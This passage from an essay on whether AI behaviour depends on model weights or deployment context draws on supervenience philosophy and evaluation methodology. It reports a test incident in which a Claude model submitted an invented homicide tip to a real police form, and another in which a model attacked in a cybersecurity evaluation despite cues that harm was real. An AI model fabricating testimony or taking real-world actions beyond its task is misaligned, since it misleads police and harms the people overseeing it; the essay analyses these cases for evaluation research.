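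Another objection is that companies already evaluate their deployments directly, by monitoring users and comparing versions of a product. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals, which may not include helping users notice a wrong answer. They think researchers should standardise what practitioners already do and add the missing measurements.

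### Safety as a property of a model in context

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a similar argument about safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They wrote that, with a few exceptions, a question about AI safety is meaningful only once a context is specified. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm is in the linked page, which the criminal need not show to the model writing the email. A model that refused to write any email of this kind would also have to refuse ordinary office and marketing emails.

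The same reasoning applies to other kinds of misuse. Someone who wants to mislead the public can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A student can ask for help with an essay without mentioning that it is homework. In each case, the model can receive the same text for a harmful use as for a harmless one, and it then has to help with both or refuse both.

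That last step assumes that a model given the same text will respond in the same way, which is the local thesis about output. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about safety therefore depends on a claim that defenders of the local view also accept.

They limited the claim mainly to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks on the model itself. They also made an exception for content that is wrong whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model can properly refuse on sight. They first put non-consensual intimate images in the same class, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person pictured has consented. A developer can still block all intimate images, but that means refusing consensual ones too.

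Since the model lacks the information, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences outside it. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account together, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

Cullen O'Keefe replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe accepted several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but held that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or deployment, and thought blanket statements excluding either were unhelpful. O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor's title is about what safety depends on, so both can be right. Better brakes make a car safer even though its safety also depends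 on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves denied that aligning models is useless.

Their example is also slightly dated. A chatbot that drafted an email in 2024 usually received only the request, whereas an agent with a browser can open the link and may find a fake login page. That would stop a careless criminal, but a more careful one can request the email before putting up the page.

### Twin Earth and the meaning of an output

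Philosophers have described cases in which things that are alike inside differ because of their surroundings. In his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a duplicate on Twin Earth, and both call their local liquid "water". Putnam argued that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his duplicate's refers to XYZ, although nothing inside their heads accounts for the difference.

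In 1979, Tyler Burge extended the idea to thoughts, with a case that depends on other people instead of chemistry. A man with arthritis comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and physical history, in a community where doctors use the word "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There he has a true belief, and it is not about arthritis in our sense.

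If Putnam and Burge are right, what a person's words and thoughts are about does not supervene on what is inside the person. It may still supervene globally, because worlds that match in their chemistry and language communities, as well as in what is inside people, would presumably match in what everyone's thoughts are about. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's duplicate in Putnam's story cannot be exact. Copies of a model's weights avoid this problem because they can be identical to the last digit.

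Cases like Burge's arise in ordinary use of language models. The date 4/5 means 4 May in London and 5 April in New York. Suppose a flight leaves on 4 May, and a model writes "Your flight leaves on 4/5" to a reader in each city. Nothing in the input shows where the reader is. The weights, input and output are the same in both cases, but only the London reader gets the right date.

Acts depend on surroundings in a more obvious way, and the argument from acts doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model has thoughts. Suppose two people each ask an agent to send the police a statement that they saw a man run from a certain house on the night of a shooting. The agents run the same weights, receive identical tokens and submit identical forms. But one person saw the man and the other made him up, so one agent delivers an honest tip and the other a false report. Likewise, an email asking for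 a deposit on a flat is an ordinary business message if the sender has a flat to let, and part of a fraud if there is no flat.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A real case came to light on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of action that Claude models had taken during testing and internal work, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the police.

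Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form on 18 July at 11:27 p.m.

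Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. Press accounts date its call to the police to 7 October, while a note at the end of the company's report gives 8 October. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Suppose the test had used a stored copy of the page, with the same address, text and form. The model would have received exactly the same tokens as input at that step, and would have been just as likely to write the same words and press the same button. But no police department would have received the form. The sentence about recalling someone would still have been untrue, since the model had seen nobody. But just as an actor who confesses to murder on stage has not confessed to anything, the model would not have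 made a false report to the police.

Anthropic's reading of the case fits this comparison. The company said that Claude appeared to be "only" producing example content for the task and was not trying to mislead anyone to reach a goal, though it added that its view might change with further analysis. The police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a homicide. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic was describing how the text came about and the police were describing what it was when it reached them.

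Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A model can recognise most of the prohibited actions from the page. But whether a submission is destructive depends on where the form sends it and what people do with it, and a practice form may look the same to the model as a real tip line.

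The case does not show that the model was blameless. The page said that it was about a real murder and that the police wanted information, so the input contained good reasons not to invent any. A test on the stored copy, which would have sent nothing to the police, would have revealed a tendency to invent tips on such pages, and that tendency belongs to the model. Anthropic is changing its training and has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring works. The second measure prevents false reports even if the weights stay the same.

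### Whether only the description changes

A defender of the local view can reply that the model did the same thing on the real site as it would have done on the copy, and that only our description differs. When Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that moment, and nothing needed to happen to her. On this reply, we likewise call a model's behaviour a "false report" because of something elsewhere.

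The comparison leaves out the effects of acts. If an investigator had read the tip, detectives might have spent hours looking for a person who did not exist, whereas a form on a stored page cannot take up anyone's time. A fraud victim loses money, and describing the act differently does not return it. These effects differ between the worlds, and they are usually why people evaluate the system.

Surroundings also affect the model's later inputs, as changing fares did in the flight example. A real form might return an error, and a real detective might reply with questions, but a stored copy would do neither.

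The honest tip and the invented one are harder for the global view, because both might go to the spam folder and have no further effects. The only difference between them is then what happened on the night of the shooting. That difference is still more than a choice of words, because a rule such as "do not help to file false reports" depends on it. The rule cannot be translated into a list of forbidden texts, since any text on the list could be someone's true testimony. Anyone who describes behaviour only as text has to give up this rule, along with most of the rules about conduct in laws and safety policies.

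The reply is right that the site being real does not help explain why the model wrote those words. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the same point about Twin Earth in the 1980s. He argued that Oscar and his duplicate share a "narrow" kind of mental content, which explains why both reach for a glass when they are thirsty. A language model's output plays the same role. But no one can tell from the output alone whether the police have received a false tip, just as no one can tell from the narrow content alone what Oscar is drinking.

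### Replication on the global view

If the global thesis is right, an evaluation result holds for one deployment and may not hold for another. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing "model M is aligned" with a claim about how M scores under a named scaffold in a named context, and they offer a template for reporting it. Reproducing a finding from deployment B would require the same weights, its clarifying scaffold, similar patients and the same arrangements for checking advice. If any of these had changed, a failure to reproduce the finding would not refute it. Similarly, a bad result in one hospital would not show that the model is unsafe in every other hospital.

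This makes failed replications hard to interpret, because there is nearly always some difference that could explain the failure. Researchers can address this by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the result holds. Vishwarupe and colleagues did this with the system prompt, and a hospital could do it with the pharmacist's review.

Some acts should not be replicated. To repeat the Philadelphia case in full, an evaluator would have to send the police another false tip. The evaluator can instead reproduce the model's output on a stored copy of the site, but must then infer from knowledge of the real site what that output would have done there. Anthropic now has to rely on this inference more often because it has moved some of its public evaluations offline.

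The inference also assumes that the model would produce the same output on the real site, but it might not if something in the input reveals which site is real. While investigating earlier incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic edited one transcript to make the setting look less like a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway. In that case, a simulated test would have been a fair guide to what the model did outside a simulation, but a single transcript cannot show that the same is true of other models or tasks.

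Evaluators can tie results to deployments without running a fresh test for every hospital. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that engineers have long assessed the safety of machines in their context of use, whereas work on frontier AI models typically looks at factors beyond any specific application. For a self-driving car, the context is an *operational design domain*, a description of the road layouts, speed limits, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to drive. It covers many roads that nobody has tested individually. An evaluator of a clinical chatbot could likewise specify a range of scaffolds, patients and forms of oversight, and test enough combinations to support a claim about the rest. This is harder for a chatbot because a new model may respond differently to a scaffold that worked well with the old one.

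## Whether the two views conflict and where to draw the boundary

Part of the global thesis follows from the local one, even though the two look like rivals. If the local thesis is true, any two running copies of a model with the same weights and full input behave alike. So if the things in two worlds can be paired so that paired things have the same weights and input, each copy behaves as its partner does, and the two worlds have the same overall pattern of behaviour. The same argument works for any sets of properties, so strong local supervenience always entails global supervenience.

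Adding to the base does not affect the argument, because a pairing that matches prompts, tools and users as well as weights and inputs still matches the weights and inputs. Anyone who accepts the local thesis must therefore agree that two worlds with the same weights, inputs and deployment contexts contain the same behaviour. The two views conflict because the global thesis adds that *only* such worlds are guaranteed to match in behaviour, which can be true only if global supervenience can hold where local supervenience fails.

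### Three ways to match two worlds

"The same overall pattern" is ambiguous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of global supervenience. A pairing *preserves* a property if each thing has it exactly when its partner does.

- **Weak global:** if some pairing of two worlds preserves the B-properties, some pairing preserves the A-properties.
- **Intermediate global:** if some pairing preserves the B-properties, at least one pairing preserves both.
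- **Strong global:** every pairing that preserves the B-properties also preserves the A-properties.

The earlier formula for global supervenience is the weak version. Suppose two hospitals have chatbots and only the first hospital's asks about allergies. Weak global supervenience allows another world, identical in every base property, where only the second hospital's chatbot asks. Exactly one chatbot asks in each world, so the chatbots can be paired across the two worlds in a way that preserves behaviour, even though the paired chatbots have different base properties. *Supervenience and Reductive Physicalism* (Demircioglu, 2011) calls this "the problem of random distribution" and illustrates it with a world in which the author and a cat called Mischa swap mental lives while their bodies stay the same.

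The intermediate version rules out that swap, but Leuenberger (2009) points out in *What Is Global Supervenience?* that adding to the base can destroy the supervenience. Suppose that the base contains only self-identity, which everything has, and that the supervening property is being the tallest giraffe. Any pairing preserves self-identity, so we can always choose one that pairs the tallest giraffes. If we add "being the smartest animal" to the base, and the tallest giraffe is also the smartest animal in one world but not in the other, no pairing can preserve both properties. This is a fault because an evaluator who holds one more thing fixed should never lose a guarantee as a result.

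Strong global supervenience has neither fault, and *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited* (Shagrir 2013) concludes that it is the most advantageous notion available. Leuenberger objects that it is stricter than what philosophers usually mean, because in a perfectly symmetrical world it forbids differences between things in matching positions. This strictness suits evaluators, who would not accept that two copies of a model might behave differently in exactly matching circumstances. From here on, "global supervenience" means the strong version. The argument that opened this section applies to every pairing, so it establishes this version too.

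### A model with and without a mail tool

In 1987, Bradford Petrie tried to show that global supervenience does not entail strong local supervenience. He described two worlds, each with two objects. In one world, both objects have a property P, but only the first has S. In the other, only the first object has P, and neither has S. The first objects of the two worlds are alike in P but differ in S, so S does not locally supervene on P. But the worlds have different patterns of P, so they are not a counterexample to global supervenience.

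Paull and Sider (1992), in *In Defense of Global Supervenience*, found a gap in the argument. Global supervenience is a claim about all possible worlds, so two worlds that fail to refute it do not establish it, because other worlds may refute it. Paull and Sider assume a *principle of isolation*, which says that any object has an exact intrinsic duplicate that exists alone in some world. If P and S are intrinsic and the objects have no parts, isolating the two first objects gives two worlds with the same pattern of P but different patterns of S, so global supervenience fails as well.

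The same gap can appear in arguments about deployments. Vishwarupe and colleagues' case of two clinics shows that the weights alone do not fix behaviour, but not that the weights, scaffold and context together do. The two deployments differ in setup as well as behaviour, so comparing them cannot test that second claim.

Paull and Sider then gave a counterexample that works. The base contains two properties, P and Q, and the supervening set contains one, M, which they define by

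Mx = Px ∧ ∃y Qy

An object has M if it has P and something in its world has Q. Now compare two worlds:

| | World w | World z |
|---|---|---|
| First object | a has P and M, but not Q | c has P, but neither Q nor M |
| Second object | b has Q, but neither P nor M | none |

The objects a and c have the same base properties, but only a has M, so M does not strongly locally supervene on P and Q.

M does globally supervene on P and Q, because any pairing of the objects in two worlds that preserves P and Q also preserves M. If x has M, then x has P and some object y has Q. The partner of x therefore has P and the partner of y has Q, so the partner of x has M. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that if the partner of x has M, so does x. Worlds w and z are not a counterexample, because one has two objects and the other has one, so their objects cannot be paired.

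Paull and Sider were writing about minds, but their case can be restated for AI. Suppose world w contains a model with certain weights (property P) and a connected mail tool (Q), while world z contains only a model with the same weights. Only the model in w can send mail (M).

The restatement also shows that M, as originally defined, requires only that a connected mail tool exist somewhere, so a copy would count as able to send mail because of a tool connected to somebody else's copy. A realistic definition must require the tool to be connected to *this* copy. Suppose two worlds each contain two copies and one connected mail tool. In the first world the tool serves one copy, and in the second it serves both. The pattern of P and Q is the same in both worlds, but a different number of copies can send mail. Under this definition, even global supervenience fails unless the base also records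 which things are connected to which. To know what each model can do, an evaluator would need a diagram of the connections as well as a full inventory of a company's models and tools.

### What the base may contain

In 1993, Jaegwon Kim explained the counterexample by saying that global and strong local supervenience seem to diverge only when the supervening set contains extrinsic properties that the base is not allowed to contain. Here, M is extrinsic, since a has it partly because of b, and the base contains only intrinsic properties.

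Two results support Kim, one of which concerns intrinsic properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oron Shagrir and Karen Bennett argued separately that strong local and strong global supervenience are equivalent if the base and the supervening set both contain only intrinsic properties. Bennett uses the principle of isolation. If two objects had the same base properties but differed in a supervening one, we could put a duplicate of each in a world of its own, and the two worlds would be a counterexample to global supervenience.

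Lewis's principle implies that a model's disposition to produce certain tokens on a certain input is intrinsic to the running copy. If so, anyone who thinks such dispositions supervene globally on the intrinsic properties of things must also accept that they supervene locally.

The other result, which Robert Stalnaker proved in 1996, is that strong global and strong local supervenience are equivalent if the base includes every property we can build from base properties using "not", "and", "or", "some", "all" and "is identical to", with infinitely long combinations allowed. This enlarged base includes properties such as "having these weights in a world with a connected mail tool", and even properties that describe an object's whole world from that object's position in it. If two objects share all these properties, we can pair the objects in their worlds so that these two are partners and every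 original base property is preserved. By strong global supervenience, the pairing also preserves the supervening properties, so the two objects share those too, as strong local supervenience requires.

A defender of the local thesis can use this result to avoid the counterexample. If "being connected to a working mail tool" counts as a base property of the model, then a and c no longer have the same base properties, and the local thesis allows them to differ in what they can do. James Klagge made a similar objection to Paull and Sider in 1995, pointing out that a has properties that c lacks, such as sharing its world with something else. The objection does not refute the counterexample, because Paull and Sider had stipulated that the base contains only P and Q, but it shows how heavily the counterexample depends on that stipulation.

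Much of the dispute about deployed models is about which properties the base may contain. Two people can agree about what every copy of a model will do but disagree about whether access to a hospital's records is a property of the model or of its surroundings. Evaluators have a practical reason to keep such properties out of the local base, since nobody acquires them by downloading the weights. If they are counted as local, a local supervenience thesis will be true more often, but someone who downloads the weights will learn less from it.

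Philosophers also disagree about whether Stalnaker's combinations produce real properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the answer depends on what properties are. If a property is whatever a predicate stands for, then negative and disjunctive predicates can stand for properties. If properties are universals, features that literally recur in different things, there may be no negative or disjunctive ones, as David Armstrong argued. If properties are ways a thing might be, "being F and not F" cannot be a property, because nothing could be that way. Ordinary usage also excludes some combinations. For example, nobody says that cats have a geological property by virtue of not being igneous, sedimentary or metamorphic.

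Stalnaker thought that this disagreement lets someone accept global supervenience and reject strong local supervenience on the physical, by saying that some of the combinations are not physical properties, or not properties at all. Demircioglu replies that neither answer helps. If we can define a mental property in physical terms, what we call the definition doesn't change that. Evaluators can take a similar attitude. "Not being connected to a mail tool" is an odd property, since even cats have it, but an evaluator who needs to know whether an agent can send mail must still check for it.

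### Kim's hydrogen atom

If strong local supervenience on weights and input does not cover acts, an evaluator might fall back on global supervenience. Kim objected that global supervenience is too weak to count as dependence. In his 1989 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he imagined a world just like ours except that "one lone hydrogen atom somewhere in deep space is slightly displaced". Global supervenience of the mental on the physical constrains only worlds that are physically identical, and the displaced atom means that these two are not. Kim argued that global supervenience therefore allows the other world to contain no minds at all.

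Paull and Sider reply that a parallel argument would discredit strong local supervenience too. Strong local supervenience constrains only exact duplicates, so it allows a near duplicate of George Bush that has one brain atom slightly out of place and no mind. If the objection were sound, no kind of supervenience would be strong enough.

Their main reply is a dilemma about the parts of the two worlds that exclude the atom. These parts match physically, and either some region of our world differs mentally from its counterpart in a way that is intrinsic to the region, or no region does. If one does, isolated duplicates of the two regions would give two physically identical worlds with different mental lives. Global supervenience rules that out, so Kim's world is impossible. If none does, whether anyone has a mind depends on where the atom is, which would be a bizarre way for the mental to depend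 on the physical, but it would still depend on it.

They illustrate the second possibility with the invented property of having a "schmind". Suppose the universe contains exactly one zillion atoms. A thing has a schmind if it has two legs and the universe contains no more than one zillion atoms. If there were one more atom anywhere, everyone would lose their schmind, even though having a schmind depends, by definition, entirely on physical facts.

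Networked software commonly depends on small, distant facts. If an administrator on another continent forgets to renew a security certificate, every agent that uses the company's mail tool can stop sending mail. People investigating the failure would look for a cause such as the expired certificate, rather than conclude that the agents' behaviour doesn't depend on the physical facts.

Paull and Sider successfully defend dependence, but their reply offers little help to someone planning a test. They prove that if A globally supervenes on B, every proposition about the pattern of A-properties is necessarily equivalent to one about the pattern of B-properties. The second proposition is a long, possibly infinite disjunction, and each disjunct lists all the B-properties of everything throughout space and time. So "some agent sends a false report" would have exact conditions in terms of weights,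 tools and surroundings, but those conditions would be a list of descriptions of entire worlds.

A possible world includes its whole history, so a test on Monday and its repeat on Tuesday happen in the same world. Global supervenience places no constraint on two events in one world unless that world is so symmetrical that a pairing of its parts could swap them. An evaluator who wants to know whether Tuesday's result should match Monday's therefore needs a claim about parts of a world.

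The local thesis is such a claim, but it has the same limit as the Bush example, since it implies nothing about how a model with one weight slightly changed would behave. Whether similar setups behave similarly is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as similarity-based supervenience.

### Regions and components

A third possible position is that behaviour supervenes on a bounded configuration larger than the single model but much smaller than the whole world.

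In 1982, Terence Horgan proposed a suitable form of supervenience that compares regions of space-time instead of objects. In its strong version, any two regions with the same intrinsic B-properties also have the same intrinsic A-properties, whether or not they are in the same world. A server room on Monday and the same room on Tuesday are two different regions, so an evaluator can compare them. Being able to send mail is extrinsic to the model, but containing a model that can send mail is intrinsic to a region that includes the model, the tool and the connection between them.

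The region must be large enough for the property. Moyer (2008), in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, gives the example of having a brother. A region that settles whether someone has a brother must include that person's life so far and the lives of their parents and any sons the parents had. Moyer calls a property *local* if some region of this kind always settles whether a thing has it. (The local thesis uses "local" differently, since it allows nothing from the surroundings into the base except the input.) The honest and invented witness statements differ in a property that is local in Moyer's sense, but the region that settles it has to reach back to the night of the shooting.

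Other properties, which Moyer calls *totality properties*, depend on the world containing nothing else that matters. Someone seven feet eleven inches tall may be the tallest person in the world, but no survey of a limited region can establish this, because someone taller may live outside it. Being the most capable model in the world is also a totality property. So is Paull and Sider's M, since only a search of the whole world could confirm that nothing in it has Q. Being connected to a mail tool is easier to check, because any connection has to reach the harness, where an engineer can look for it.

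Regions are an awkward way to describe a deployment, however. If the model runs in Iowa and the mail server is in Ireland, a single unbroken region that contains both also contains a good deal of the Atlantic. Kim's *multiple-domain supervenience*, from 1988, selects the relevant things by how they are related instead of by where they are. It starts with two sets of things, D₁ and D₂, and a relation R between them. Write R|x for everything in D₂ to which x has the relation R. In the strong version, for any x and y in D₁ and any worlds w₁ and w₂:

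if R|x in w₁ is B-indiscernible from R|y in w₂, then x in w₁ is A-indiscernible from y in w₂

Philosophers have used this definition for statues and their clay. If a statue and its clay are two things, we can still say that the statue's shape cannot vary unless the clay's does. For deployed models, D₁ could be the set of agents, D₂ the set of components and R the relation "runs on". The claim would then be that two agents act alike if the weights, harnesses, tools and other components they run on are alike. If R is identity, each thing is related only to itself, and the definition reduces to strong local supervenience.

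R must be chosen carefully. Two customers of one service may use the same weights, harness and mail tool at the same moment. If those are the only components, the definition requires both agents to behave alike, which they won't if one customer has asked for a refund and the other for a poem. The components must therefore include each conversation's input and memory. A quick way to find omissions in a proposed configuration is to check whether two agents could share everything in it and still act differently.

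### Candidate boundaries and condition policies

Zhu and colleagues reached a similar position from work on testing agents, without referring to supervenience. They argue that an agent's score is ambiguous until the evaluator has chosen a *candidate boundary* and a *condition policy*. The candidate boundary specifies what is being compared and which components belong to it. The condition policy determines whether the evaluator will hold everything outside that boundary fixed, match it across candidates or vary it on purpose.

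Suppose that two language models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the scores support a comparison of the models under that harness. If each ran in an agent that its developers had optimised separately, the scores compare two complete agents, and the four-point gap might be due to the harnesses. Robustness is a further question, about whether a result for a model or an agent survives changes in its conditions. In the case of an agent that books flights, the two decisions give four kinds of test:

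| What is compared | Outside conditions fixed or matched | Outside conditions varied over a declared range |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which model books more flights in the same harness? | Does a model's success rate hold up in other harnesses? |
| The complete agent | Which agent books more flights under the same rules? | Does an agent's success rate hold up when the airline's website changes? |

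The same component can fall inside or outside the boundary, depending on the candidate. When the candidate is a model, the system prompt is one of its conditions, so changing the prompt tests the model's robustness. The same change produces a different candidate if the candidate is a complete agent that includes the prompt. A boundary can also divide a single prompt. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's own requirements, such as the format for a tool call, from the worked examples and planning routines that a harness adds. Every candidate has to meet the benchmark's requirements, but the harness's additions are part of the candidate only when it is a complete agent.

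The boundary also affects what counts as a failure. Microsoft's Azure service may block a request under its content policy before the model generates anything, and a benchmark that scores only final answers may record the blocked request as a failed task. That result is not evidence about the model's ability to solve the task, but it is a real failure if the system being evaluated is the product customers will use, including Azure's filter, because the customer did not get an answer.

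A robustness test holds the candidate fixed, changes the conditions and looks for a difference in the score. A large difference shows that the score does not supervene on the candidate alone. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it does, because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, no finite set of changes establishes robustness to every deployment. Comparing models in one harness holds the conditions fixed, so it doesn't test whether the score depends on them. Zhu and colleagues add that a reference harness is not neutral and may suit some families of models better than others.

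### What makes a boundary non-arbitrary

If evaluators can choose any boundary they like, "behaviour supervenes on the configuration" may seem empty. Zhu and colleagues limit that choice by requiring that any material difference between runs either belong to the candidate or be one the evaluator has chosen to vary, since any other difference is a confound. But this requirement doesn't settle which components belong to the candidate.

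One answer is that a boundary is in the right place if, once everything inside it is fixed, nothing outside it affects the behaviour in question. This is the condition of screening off, applied to a whole configuration. Under this condition, the boundary depends on facts as well as choices, because an evaluator can change something outside it and see whether the behaviour changes. The condition also explains why an output and an act can need different boundaries. The airline's booking system lies outside the boundary for the next token's probabilities but inside the one for whether a traveller gets a seat, while the colour of the server lies outside both.

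This condition doesn't always select a single boundary. In the earlier example of the service that answered in French, one could record the exact token sequence that reached the model, or one could record the user's message, the saved preference and the rules by which the software combined them. Either record, together with the weights and decoding settings, fixes the output distribution, and neither contains the other. Someone investigating a past response will want the token sequence, while a hospital choosing a chatbot needs the other kind of record because its patients haven't sent any messages yet.

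The choice of boundary can also depend on who controls each part of the system. A company that sells a clinical chatbot can change the harness, so it can reasonably be held responsible for how the model and harness perform together. The pharmacist who reviews the chatbot's advice works for the hospital. A test that includes the pharmacist is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the system, but the company could not promise the same result at another hospital.

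Evaluators can also build a boundary instead of looking for one. BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information on the web, has no fixed set of pages, so its results depend on the search service and on what is online that day. BrowseComp-Plus removes that dependence by supplying a fixed collection of documents. Zhu and colleagues cite WebArena, a set of websites that researchers host themselves, as evidence that an environment can be both realistic and reproducible, in answer to the usual complaint that closed environments are less realistic. They regard live and controlled tests as complementary. An agent tested only on unchanging webpages may still be confused when a page changes in use.

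Evaluators need to declare the boundary before they see the results, wherever they draw it. Suppose a developer reports that an agent refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and an outside team measures 80%. The developer points out that the team's system prompt gave a different date. If the date was part of the declared configuration, the team did not repeat the original test. If the developer added it afterwards, the original claim has failed, and the developer needs a new experiment in which only the date changes. Without this rule, no result could count against the claim, because the developer could answer every failed replication by adding another item to the base.

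## Whether the same weights and input give the same output

Two copies of a model with the same weights can produce different text from the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, depending on whether the server processes the prompt alone or together with other people's requests. The local thesis should be safest in this case, because the weights and tokens are the same and greedy decoding involves no random draw. Many people assume that greedy decoding always gives the same text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists benchmark evaluations, regression tests and the use of one model to grade another among the practices that rely on this assumption.

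### Why the order of addition matters

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Language models commonly run in a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only multiples of 1/128, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give three numbers for which this matters: 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, then

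(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 = 0.0043 + 1.0 → 1.0078

because 1.0043 is more than halfway from 1 to 1.0078 and rounds up. If it starts with the large number, then

(1.0 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 → 1.0 + 0.0027 → 1.0

because each small number is too small to survive rounding by itself. FP32, a format with more digits, gives the same answer in both orders here, though other numbers can expose a discrepancy in FP32 too.

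A language model computes each token's score from many sums, using a graphics processor (GPU) with many cores working at once. The order of addition typically doesn't depend on which core finishes first. A popular explanation of the differences between runs was that it does, but Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They point out that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices a thousand times and get exactly the same result every time.

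### Batches of requests

The order of addition depends on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server has at a given moment and processes together for speed. Small GPU programs called *kernels* do the processing. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine their partial results.

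For example, if one core adds the three numbers above (1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027) from left to right, it gets 1.0. If one core takes the 1.0 while another adds the two small numbers, the combined result is 1.0078. A kernel is *batch-invariant* if it gives each request the same result regardless of batch size, and most kernels are not.

Usually the differences are too small to matter, because the same token still has the highest score. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of a model that had produced identical text up to a certain point. In one run, the next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the other, it was "have" at 46.65%, ahead of "know" at 46.64%. In the first run, the two tokens' scores differed by about 0.125. That is the smallest difference BF16 can represent for scores between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step may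 have separated the runs.

Once two responses differ by one token, every later token is generated from different preceding text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server would batch them. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After it, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

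Thinking Machines measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Later near-ties between candidate tokens split the responses further. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

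### What fixes the server's outputs and what fixes one user's

Thinking Machines note that the server in this experiment can be called deterministic. If it received exactly the same requests again and grouped them in the same way, it would give exactly the same responses. Yet a single user who repeats a request may get a different response. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the full inputs in a batch and y₁, …, yₙ the outputs. The whole set of outputs is a function of the weights and the whole set of inputs:

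(y₁, …, yₙ) = F(W, s₁, …, sₙ)

With the weights W held constant, the users' inputs jointly fix their outputs, but the first user's input s₁ does not by itself fix that user's output y₁.

Two runs of one request that give different text are therefore a counterexample to the local thesis, even on its wide reading. Lewis's proviso about laws does not save the thesis, because both runs use the same engine and follow the same rules, one of which is to add differently when the batch is small. Even weak local supervenience fails, since the two runs can happen in the same world, even at the same moment on two servers. The property of answering "Queens" is like Paull and Sider's property M, which an object has partly because of what else exists.

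Gond and colleagues found that most kernels treat every item in a batch alike and change their method only when the batch size changes. With such kernels, the first user's next token depends only on W, s₁ and n, so the words in the other requests make no difference. But the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish, so another user's long essay can still affect the first user's response by staying in the batch longer.

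Past requests can also matter, because engines often reuse stored intermediate results for text that many prompts share, such as a system prompt. The reused results would equal freshly computed ones in exact arithmetic, but with rounding they may not, because the engine processes the remaining text in a piece of a different size. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that no two share a batch. Responses could still differ depending on what the engine had stored.

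Someone could restore the thesis by counting the batch as part of the input. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) consider this in *Stochastic CHAOS* but reject it because each user expects the same response to the same prompt, whatever else the system is doing. Counting the batch would also remove the limit on what counts as "input", and without that limit the local thesis would be true by definition. It is better to treat the whole server as a region in Horgan's sense. Two such regions that match in weights, software, hardware, stored results and the timing of all requests would match in all their outputs.

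### How much rounding changes scores

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on the same benchmarks with greedy decoding in twelve settings: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The prompts and the engine stayed the same. They calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve settings.

The largest variation was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16. In FP16, which keeps a few more digits, it was 5.74, and in FP32 it was zero. The rest of the setup stayed the same, so the drop to zero is good evidence that rounding caused the variation.

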